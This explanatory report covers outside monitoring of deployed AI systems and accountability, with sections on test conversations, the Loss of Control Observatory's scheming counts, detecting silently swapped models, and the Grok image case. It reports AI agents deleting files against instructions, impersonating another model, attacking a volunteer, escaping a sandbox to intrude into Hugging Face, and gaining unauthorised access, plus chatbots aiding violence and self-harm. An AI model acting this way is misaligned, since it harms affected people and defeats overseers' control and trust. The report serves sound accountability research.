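# Third-party monitoring of deployed AI systems and who is accountable for it

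## Who watches deployed AI systems from outside, and what accountability means

Third-party monitoring of deployed AI means that people outside an AI company watch a system the public already uses and report its failures. Journalists, charities, academics, campaigners and ordinary users all do it. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Meta AI, the chatbot that teenagers can open inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. The chatbot regularly missed signs of self-harm, and when testers prompted it, it joined in planning a joint suicide. The group published these results for parents. In September 2025, Torney (2025) testified to the US Senate on the group's behalf about the emotional dependency that companion chatbots can create in teenagers.

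A deployed system is one that people already use for real purposes, rather than one its makers are still testing before release. The developer builds the system, and the deployer provides it to its own customers, staff or the public. Meta is both for Meta AI, while a bank that buys a language model for its help page is only a deployer. An outside monitor is a person or organisation that watches a deployed system and has no contract with the company and receives no payment from it. A contracted auditor examines the system under an agreement with the company, which usually pays for the work. The agreement covers what the auditor can access and the terms for publishing the findings.

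People use "third party" both for auditors a company hires and for overseers with no tie to it, which causes a good deal of confusion. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the convention from other industries, in which a company performs first-party audits on its own products, a customer or other contractual counterparty performs second-party audits, and an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose performs third-party audits. A consultant hired by the company can therefore count as a third party, although the paper keeps the word "external" for overseers with no employment or contractual tie. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) reported an earlier proposal by Raji that used "third party" more strictly, for civil society groups, law firms, journalists and academics with no contract. AI companies tend to use the looser sense. The Frontier Model Forum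 (2025), an industry body whose members build the most advanced models, describes third-party assessments as a supplement to a developer's internal work, useful for confirming the developer's own evaluations and safety claims.

### Contract, payment and legal mandate

An outside monitor has no contract with the company, takes no money from it, and usually has no legal mandate to inspect it. Each of these conditions has its own effects, although writers often describe all three as "independent".

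A contract mainly governs access and publication. In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI systems, assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text that the models write before they answer, and to a wide range of non-public information. In return, the companies decided which of that information METR could disclose, and each could withdraw silently before giving its approval. The evaluator also has a continuing duty to keep information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that sorts what its staff learn into six levels of sensitivity. METR's first work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's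 Claude was under a stricter non-disclosure agreement, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had no right or responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies.

An outside monitor doesn't have this access and has no duty of confidentiality. It has usually accepted the company's terms of service, however, because anyone who opens an account does so. "No contract" therefore has to mean no contract about the monitoring, and a company may still invoke its terms of service against someone who tests its product in a way it dislikes.

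Who pays an auditor can affect the auditor's judgement, and the best evidence for this comes from outside AI. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool distributed by the government than when the audited firm paid them. Studies of vehicle inspection add that car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one, so letting the audited party select its auditor can also weaken an audit. An outside monitor avoids both pressures, but its income is uncertain. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for such work unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund.

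A legal mandate can compel a company to give evaluators access. The EU's AI Act lets official evaluators examine general-purpose models through the interfaces that software developers use, and through further technical means such as source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft rules under which those means would include a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. An outside monitor without a mandate can ask for the same access, but the company can refuse. On the other hand, nobody can order such a monitor to examine a particular product, or to keep examining it next year. A mandate does not guarantee independence. American law, for example, requires audits of listed companies' accounts, but the companies choose and pay the auditors.

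### Hard cases

A monitor can take government money without becoming an official inspector. A government institute funds the Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project, but the observatory still counts as an outside monitor because the institute is not the company being watched and the grant gives the observatory no power to inspect anyone. The funding would matter more if the observatory examined a system that the same government had built or deployed.

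METR counts as a contracted auditor for its 2026 exercise because the work rested on agreements about access and disclosure, even though the companies did not pay for it. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It also acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Refusing a fee had not removed the pressure that comes from needing access again. When METR tests a public model without an agreement, it is an outside monitor of that model, so the same organisation's role can change from one project to the next.

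Free services are harder to classify. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies measure use of their models. Those tokens are worth money, and a company can stop supplying them. A sensible test is whether the monitoring would stop if a company withdrew them.

A campaign group whose donors own shares in a rival of the company it criticises still meets the definition of a third-party monitor, because none of its money comes from the company it monitors. A group can therefore meet the definition without being neutral. Such donors may influence which products the group tests and which results it publicises, so readers need to know who they are. METR addresses one version of this problem by refusing donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

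A user who posts a screenshot of a chatbot's dangerous answer is an outside monitor only in a minimal sense, with no monitoring contract, payment or mandate. Raji and colleagues observe that the discovery of AI harms depends heavily on such ad hoc reports, which become known when social media or the press take them up. Unlike a charity that announces a standing programme of tests, the user has not committed to looking for the next failure, and nobody could reasonably drop another precaution because of one post.

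The most awkward case, which came to light in June 2026, is a Meta project called "Cannes" that a firm named Covalen ran. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an investigation of the project by the magazine WIRED. Hundreds of contractors created accounts with false ages under 18 and sent prompts and images to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the companion chatbot service Character.AI. One round, finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts, and the project was still active in April 2026. A spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, many written as if by a child in crisis, included hundreds about suicide and self-harm, hundreds about eating disorders and at least 239 about sex or romance.

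Meta called this testing responsible and industry-standard, and denied using competitors' answers to train its own models. The companies tested had not known about it. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* reports that Character.AI said the testing violated its terms of service, OpenAI was looking into the matter, and Google said it had not approved the tests but could not tell whether they broke its terms. What Meta did with the results remains unclear. Mint's *Meta contractors posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini* cites an internal Covalen document mentioning datasets for "model comparison and compliance". It also reports that workers feared they might accidentally generate or preserve child sexual abuse material.

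The project meets the formal definition of outside monitoring, but it does nothing to help anyone hold a company to account, which is what makes such monitoring worthwhile. The contractors had no monitoring agreement with OpenAI, Google or Character.AI and took no money from them, and a child-safety charity might have sent many of the same prompts. But Meta, a competitor, paid for the work and kept the answers. If the tests exposed a dangerous failure in ChatGPT, Meta did not tell OpenAI or parents.

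### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European public bodies, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Companies and politicians use the word more loosely, to mean something close to openness or good conduct.

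The relationship has three stages. Suppose a regulator investigates a chatbot that encouraged users to harm themselves. The developer must first supply its test results and explain why it released the product. The regulator then questions the developer, and can challenge whether the information is complete and whether the release was justified. Finally, the regulator reaches a judgement, which may lead to a fine, an order to change the product, or nothing. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so a regulator that questions a company closely and then clears it has still held it to account. The consequences may also be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and they may come from a different body. In many countries, for example, ombudsmen can expose mismanagement but cannot enforce a remedy, so they leave it to parliament to put pressure on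 the minister.

On this definition, publishing information is not enough. A developer that posts a long safety report gives potential forums useful information, but the developer chose what to include, and the report gives nobody the right to question the developer. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call it to account. A company may show a good deal of the virtue even if it is subject to hardly any such mechanisms.

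An outside monitor is usually neither the actor nor the forum. When Common Sense Media tested Meta AI, the conduct in question was Meta's, and the charity had no power to make Meta explain it. The charity provided information that parents could use in deciding what to allow and senators could use in deciding what to ask. Its position resembles an ombudsman's, but without the official standing.

A monitor can also act as a forum. Bovens includes journalists among possible forums, and WIRED partly filled that role in the Meta case. It put questions to the companies, Meta offered a justification, and readers could judge it. But Covalen did not respond, and no rule obliged it to. Bovens has a similar doubt about interest groups and charities, because organisations increasingly address their accounts to these groups, which often have no way to pass judgement or impose sanctions. Monitors of this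 kind can act as informal forums so long as the company cares about its reputation.

Accountability also differs from responsibility, liability and blame, which people commonly confuse with it. A party is responsible for an outcome if one can rightly attribute the outcome, or the task of preventing it, to that party. Liability is a legal obligation to pay or suffer a penalty. Blame is disapproval of whoever people think, rightly or wrongly, is at fault.

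When a deployed AI system fails, accountability, responsibility, liability and blame can each fall on a different party, so finding that one party is accountable or liable does not settle where the others stand. Suppose a hospital runs a symptom-checking chatbot from an outside developer. The developer's engineers carelessly remove a safeguard in an update, and the chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to wait until morning. The engineers are responsible for the error, but the hospital's chief executive is accountable for the case and has to explain it to the health regulator. A court orders the developer to pay damages, because the law commonly makes employers liable for their employees' mistakes at work. Newspapers blame a charity that had tested the chatbot and found nothing seriously wrong. Public administration has long divided these roles in a similar way, with ministers taking the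 blame before parliament for the acts of officials they may never have met.

### The argument for independence, and who can achieve it

Raji and colleagues did much to develop the argument that AI needs examiners independent of the companies, partly by pointing to the history of facial recognition testing. For years the US standards agency NIST regularly tested facial recognition software without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. It began measuring them after an outside study, *Gender Shades*, exposed such differences. NIST's tests then showed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

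Their other reasons concern incentives. Internal auditors tend to look at what worries regulators and customers, so a company that sells software to police forces will attend to the police and may neglect the people police stop. Companies can also control what their examiners publish. HireVue, which sells AI recruitment tools, commissioned an audit of its own product, handled the publicity itself and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the results.

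Much of the supporting evidence comes by analogy from pollution, accounting and vehicle testing, and some of it is mixed. An auditor who returns to the same firm grows more lenient but also learns how the firm works, and studies of compulsory rotation have reached different conclusions about which effect is larger. Raji and her co-authors also do not think that volunteers can do the whole job. They surveyed thirteen audit schemes in other fields and found that every one gave auditors some access to confidential information, which outsiders who examine AI rarely get. They recommend a national system for reporting incidents, a board to oversee auditors, and payment through a regulator or central fund. More recent proposals for paid auditing of the leading developers would use contracts to give auditors comparable depth of access.

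*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when the examiners can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. It adds two practical conditions, that the examiners can run and repeat the tests and that they can continue the work over time. Its framework, called PAAI for power, access, adequacy and independence, divides power into design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, funding and model access the test depends on.

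Adan and colleagues assessed the independence of twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. One such project was Uhura, a benchmark for African languages. Its team tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through commercial interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI. The researchers consider such credits a weaker basis for independence than a philanthropic grant, because the provider can withdraw them. Only two projects reached high independence. One studied speech recognition and the other sentiment analysis, whereas most outside monitors watch closed commercial chatbots.

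Wealth alone does not explain the pattern. In three joint testing exercises by national AI safety institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada contributed language work and analysis, but the published reports do not document either running a model. The researchers acknowledge that they worked from public documents, which may omit some roles, and that their definitions partly build in the link between infrastructure and independence.

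The finding about continuity may be the most important one for outside monitors. All twelve projects ran on time-limited resources, and none of the five that benchmarked model capabilities documented computing access beyond its current project. A team without such access could publish a sound test of this year's model but be unable to repeat it on the next.

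## What an outside monitor can and cannot see

A monitoring method's coverage is the share of a system's uses, users and failures that the method could detect. Outside monitors don't have the company's logs or internal test results, so they rely on their own tests of the product, the system's public posts, and reports from users and journalists. A tester with a new account can learn how a chatbot answers a teenager's first question, but not how it answers a lonely adult after three months of daily conversation. Good coverage of users doesn't guarantee good coverage of failures. A charity that tests a chatbot in forty languages may cover nearly every group of users and still miss a failure that occurs only when the chatbot can open someone's email.

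### Test conversations

The most direct method is to open an account and talk to the system. In March 2026 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, published tests of ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Character.AI, Replika and Snapchat's My AI. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* describes 18 scenarios, split evenly between the United States and Ireland, in which researchers imitated distressed teenagers whose questions turned towards planning violence. The imagined targets included schools, politicians and religious sites. The test accounts posed as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The researchers ran the tests in November and December 2025. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning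 violent attacks* reports that they analysed 720 responses. That is an average of four responses per chatbot for each scenario.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped the would-be attacker in more than half of their responses. The other two, Claude and My AI, refused more often than they helped. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude actively discouraged the user in 76%. Character.AI went further than the others and encouraged violence in seven instances.

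The comparison between products is the strongest part of the study. Every chatbot faced the same scenarios, and a gap as wide as the one between Claude and Perplexity is hard to attribute to chance. CCDH also argued that Claude's refusals prove that effective safeguards exist, which is a fair inference, at least for these scenarios. The percentages are a much weaker guide to ordinary use. A Gizmodo reporter thought the findings were limited in scope and statistical rigour, and it would be a mistake to read 97% as the share of Meta AI's conversations that go wrong. CCDH chose the scenarios because they were dangerous, and hardly anyone who opens Meta AI is planning an attack. Responses within one scenario also tend to resemble each other, so 72 responses provide less information than 72 unrelated conversations would.

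The results also became outdated quickly. When CNN asked the companies to comment, Meta mentioned an unspecified fix, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's safety features, and Google and OpenAI said they had moved to new models. Someone would have to run the scenarios again to find out whether those changes worked.

A tester can see a chatbot's replies but not what the company does about a user's account. beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, which reproduces CCDH's summary of the study, mentions a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT internally and the company had banned the account, but it did not alert the police. Test conversations with the chatbot would not have revealed that decision.

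### Public outputs and shared transcripts

Some AI systems produce their output in public. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to users on the social network X, so researchers could count the sexualised images it posted there without prompting it themselves. Collecting public outputs captures real use and lets a monitor calculate what share of them is harmful, but it misses the system's private outputs.

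Users also publish private conversations, usually as screenshots. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects these in bulk. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the observatory searches them for scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's developers or deployers did not intend. The observatory also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an AI agent deleting files against instructions, even if the agent hid nothing.

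The team first searched X for posts that mentioned an AI system, contained a word suggesting either scheming or a reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, told to keep borderline cases, discarded the obviously irrelevant posts and left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its images and scored the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that clearly shows misaligned or covert behaviour, and a scheming-related explanation must be more plausible than innocent ones, but the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. The model gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.

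Many of those posts described the same events; 112 were about one agent deleting a user's emails. Software grouped similar posts and the researchers checked the larger groups by hand, which left 698 distinct incidents. They made some mistakes in checking. For example, they split one group of five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, although by their own descriptions two of the posts were later reports of events already in the group. The effect on the total is tiny, but it shows how much the count depends on judgement.

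The threshold matters far more. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and then published a blog post attacking the volunteer who had rejected the code.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts with the same rubric. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. The researchers then ran nine language models on the same posts three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the experts' consensus, at 0.77. That is respectable, but it doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a person, because a consensus of two people is steadier than either person's own ratings and therefore easier to agree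 with. Picking the best of nine models on only 52 posts also somewhat inflates the top score. The team chose the 52 posts to include clear examples and clear non-examples, so the result can't show how many of the 895 high-scoring posts were mistakes.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that incident reports may rest on doctored screenshots, exaggerated stories, ordinary errors that a user mistook for scheming, or laboratory experiments presented as real use. Their main defence is the scoring prompt, which told the model to reject jokes, scams and promotional posts, to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain, and to label experiments so that the team could exclude them. The researchers read the highest-scoring incidents themselves and looked into the background of some. They did not contact everyone who posted, and they accept that some reports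 may be false. Links to shared chats are safer evidence than screenshots because a user can't alter the conversation behind the link.

Omissions are probably a bigger problem than fakes. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) explains that an incident is counted only if someone notices it, recognises it as significant and posts about it on X, and that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. Confidentiality may prevent a nurse or a civil servant who sees the same behaviour from posting about it. Nobody notices a deception that succeeds completely, so the method is weakest at detecting the scheming that worries researchers most.

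### Why more reports need not mean more frequent failure

The observatory found 65 incidents in its first month of data and 319 in its last, 4.9 times as many. The number of incidents that reach a monitor depends on how often people use the systems, multiplied by how often the systems fail and how often someone notices a failure and publishes it. Suppose that AI agents fail once in every 10,000 sessions and that users publicly report one in every 100 failures. Then 65 million sessions produce 65 reports. If use grows to 319 million sessions, there will be 319 reports, even though the agents are as reliable as before.

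Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that incidents rose simply because people were talking more about AI misbehaviour. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3, so the increase in incidents goes well beyond a general increase in complaints. But neither comparison measures how much people were using agents, and only the developers know how many sessions took place. OpenClaw, a popular free framework for running agents, was released during the period, along with several new models suited to the same work. The researchers say that wider deployment, heavier use or changes in reporting could explain the rise.

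Later counts have moved in both directions. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the observatory's August update, gives 158 incidents for June, 306 for July, and a total of 1,664 by 9 August. The near-doubling in July made headlines, but June's figure was half that of the month to 12 March. In the 30 days to 7 August the observatory recorded 11.3 incidents a day, about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. It seems unlikely that the reliability of AI agents doubled in the spring and then halved in July, so changes in use and reporting habits probably explain a good part of the movement.

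### Donated conversations

Researchers can also ask users to download and donate their chat histories. Unlike posts on X, these histories include the ordinary conversations in which nothing went wrong, so researchers can calculate failures per conversation among the donors. They can also include long private exchanges that a tester would struggle to imitate, such as a year of nightly conversations with a chatbot.

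The weakness of donated conversations is that donors volunteer. Someone ashamed of a conversation about self-harm may delete it before donating, and an employee may have no right to share work chats. People who died after using a chatbot can't donate, although their families sometimes can. A rate calculated from donated conversations therefore describes the donors, and researchers can apply it to other users only to the extent that they know how the two groups differ. The method also depends on the company providing a usable download, or on the user having a legal right to the data.

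### Databases of reported incidents

Incident databases collect harms that others have already reported, mostly in the press. They are especially useful because they include people who never used the system that harmed them. For example, a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match or a cyclist hit by a robotaxi has no chat transcript to post.

The contents of incident databases depend on what their editors look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, added between May and July 2026. About 15 of them concern Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election and worked backwards through the local coverage. Only 11 entries worldwide fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. These counts don't show that fake videos in Kosovo were a bigger problem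 than misbehaving AI agents worldwide, and Atherton warns readers against treating the clusters as measures of frequency.

Entries can also arrive late. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and the February 2026 email deletion, which many people posted about on X at the time. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had captured only a small fraction of their incidents. They put this down to journalists' preference for stories with a human victim and measurable harm, which incidents like a deleted folder rarely involve.

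The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that draws on news articles and held about 18,712 incidents and hazards in late 2026. Software does much of the work, which produces some odd entries. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry, with an AI-generated summary, that covers all 300 reported events in the observatory's July count. Another entry rests on a viral Reddit post about layoffs at an unnamed software company. The monitor also shows incidents as a share of all AI news. That share has fallen even as incidents attract more press attention, but it doesn't indicate what share of AI uses go wrong.

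### Detecting a silently changed model

A monitor's findings apply to the version it tested, and companies can change versions without announcing it. A provider may compress a model to cut running costs, train it further, or send some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of how to detect such substitutions, notes that even subtle changes might affect a model's safety or introduce biases, and that substitution invalidates benchmark results obtained through the provider's interface.

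To detect a change in a model, a monitor has to compare patterns across many answers, because the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this by running an authentic copy of the model on the examiner's own computers. In such a test, the examiner scores many answers from the authentic copy and sees where the provider's answer ranks among them. If both come from the same model, every rank is equally likely over many prompts. If the provider's answers cluster at one end, the models differ. The queries follow no pattern that a provider could easily spot, so a dishonest provider would struggle to recognise the test and send it to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues found that their test detected compression, harmful retraining and model substitution more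 reliably than earlier methods when the number of queries was limited.

It is harder to detect that a provider has substituted another model for the advertised one when only a fraction of requests are rerouted. Honest providers also alter the answers when they adjust settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, or add default instructions that users never see, so a crude test would wrongly flag them. An honest change of settings tends to shift the whole batch of answers, whereas partial substitution leaves individual answers that remain improbable for the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, uses this difference to detect substitution. In trials on commercial services and artificial mixtures, its method detected low rates of substitution with few queries while keeping false alarms under control.

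An outsider can compare a service's answers with those of the advertised model only if the developer has released the model's weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can run a reference copy of the models behind ChatGPT. For closed systems, a monitor can send the same prompts every week and compare the new answers with the old ones. A shift larger than the usual variation shows that something changed, but not whether the company altered the model, the hidden instructions or a safety filter, or whether users are worse off. The monitor also needs to test the product people use, since a company can change its consumer app without changing the interface for software developers.

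### What a clean result supports

Suppose a monitor runs 500 tests and finds no failures. If a fraction *p* of all conversations go wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen conversation is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 500 independent ones are all clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 500 times. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before a completely clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The answer here is about 0.006, or 0.6%. In general the limit is close to three divided by the number of tests, which gives the calculation its name, the rule of three. (The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.)

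Finding no failures in 500 tests is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, or 6,000 failures a day for a chatbot that holds a million conversations daily.

| Random tests, all clean | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But a system that fails once in 10,000 conversations, and so 100 times a day, would pass 500 random tests about 95% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests, which few charities could afford. Meta's contractors ran more than that in a single round of the Cannes project, but Meta is one of the world's richest companies.

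The calculation also depends on the tests being a random sample of real use. An outside monitor can almost never arrange this, because the company holds the logs that show what real use looks like. The monitor's testers tend to write short conversations, from new accounts, in languages they speak. Suppose a chatbot fails only in very long conversations, which make up 2% of the total, and half of those go wrong. The overall failure rate is then 1%, or 10,000 conversations a day, well above the limit in the first row of the table. Short tests would find none of these failures, no matter how many the monitor ran. Repeating one prompt 500 times has a similar flaw, because it measures only the system's response to that prompt.

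Deliberately chosen tests are still worth running. If a monitor suspects that a chatbot handles distressed teenagers badly, 500 conversations imitating such teenagers will probably expose the problem much sooner than 500 random ones, most of which would concern homework and recipes. CCDH's method was sensible for that reason. Finding a failure this way proves that it can happen, while finding none gives the monitor some evidence about the situations it chose and very little about others.

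### Tracing a failure to its source

A monitor may see the harm clearly and still not know which system caused it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems on its own. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the intrusion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) dates the public attribution to 21 July, when Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. The models had escaped from an internal OpenAI test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* confirms that Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

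Hugging Face was unusually well placed to investigate. It is an AI company that uses AI in its own defences, and it later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions in a forensic timeline. Even so, the public learned whose models were responsible only after OpenAI had examined its own records. A charity with a ChatGPT account could have contributed nothing, because one of the models was unreleased and the incident began inside a private test. IST adds that the full range of affected organisations remains unclear, and that a victim with weaker defences could have suffered much greater damage.

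Whoever runs the agents can easily attribute their actions. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 17 unsanctioned actions during its own cyber tests and could assign 15 to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to one running GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider reading a transcript can't be as certain. In one case in the observatory's collection, an agent built on Kimi, a Chinese model, was supposed to call on Claude Opus, failed, and pretended to be it for seven hours. Anyone who saw a screenshot from the middle of that session would have blamed the wrong company. In the matplotlib case, outsiders at first couldn't tell whether the agent's owner had told it to attack the volunteer. The owner later published the agent's instructions, which contained nothing explicitly designed to produce that behaviour.

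Companies can also find failures in their logs that are too rare for outsiders to detect. Later in July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found six (about one in 23,500) in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, the earliest dating from April. An outsider allowed to inspect 500 of those runs at random would have had roughly a 2% chance of seeing any of the six. KQED notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that this doesn't mean Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies have had none.

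## How an outside finding makes a company answer

An outside monitor can't fine a company or order it to explain itself, so its finding changes something only if someone with power over the company takes it up. That may be a regulator or a court, but also customers who can leave, investors who can sell, or a newspaper whose questions the company doesn't want to ignore.

Repairing a failure takes six steps. The monitor detects the failure and publishes what it found. A forum takes up the finding. The company answers, the forum imposes a consequence or makes one seem likely, and the company changes the system. The process can stop at any of these steps.

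### Where findings get stuck

A company partly controls what an outside monitor can see, and therefore what it can detect. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, partly because X had restricted researchers' access to data. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh complains on behalf of the research group AlgorithmWatch that X blocked the group's work on AI-generated sexual images.

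A monitor may be unable to publish the evidence for what it finds. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms and AI systems, found sexualised images of minors that xAI's Grok had generated. It described the images but did not release them, so readers had to trust the description. Other monitors keep quiet because they fear a lawsuit.

An outside finding fails to make a company answer when an organization with power over that company chooses not to act. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 28 women's groups and other campaigners asked Apple and Google to act over Grok, since both companies' app stores prohibit apps that produce such images. Neither company had removed Grok by 22 January 2026.

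A company can also reply without explaining anything. As complaints about Grok mounted in early January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from the chatbot's own account about "lapses in safeguards" and urgent fixes. A chatbot can produce such a sentence on request. The post didn't identify the safeguard that had failed or the person who had approved the feature without it. Elon Musk, who runs both X and xAI, wrote on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. His post addressed the conduct of users, although people had also complained about the company's.

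Legal consequences depend on whether the law applies to the product, and they come slowly because a regulator must first gather evidence and hear from the company. The company may fix only the part that the monitor tested. An outsider can discover this only by testing again, which many monitors can't afford.

A company that expects a fine may change its product long before anyone imposes one, as X did with Grok.

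### Grok in January 2026

Users on X can summon Grok's account under someone else's post and ask it to alter the photo, and it posts the result as a public reply. During December 2025, more and more users asked it to undress the people in the pictures. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

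Women were finding the altered pictures under their own posts, so it didn't take a monitoring organisation to notice the problem. The newsletter Indicator cites an estimate by Copyleaks, a company that sells AI-detection software, of roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, after two members of parliament took action, so a forum was already at work before the first large study appeared.

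AI Forensics published that study, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content, and classified them with a Google vision model. In 53% of the images, someone was in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. The model classified 2% of all the images as showing a person aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions, although a check of that size could easily miss an error of several percentage points. Bouchaud expressly declined to assess whether X had broken any law.

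On the day of publication, Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users in the UK. Fortune (2026) reported AI Forensics' figures on 6 January. A day later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh had identified about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours. On 8 January the European Commission extended to the end of 2026 an order that X keep all its internal documents about Grok.

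X imposed its first restriction on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ by a day), limiting image generation through Grok's account to paying users. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a follow-up to the first report, found that verified users had accounted for 22% of the images before the change and for virtually all of them afterwards. Anyone willing to pay could still generate the images. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. California's Attorney General opened another investigation on 14 January.

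That day X also announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also promised to block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it’s illegal" (quoted in Storey, *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*).

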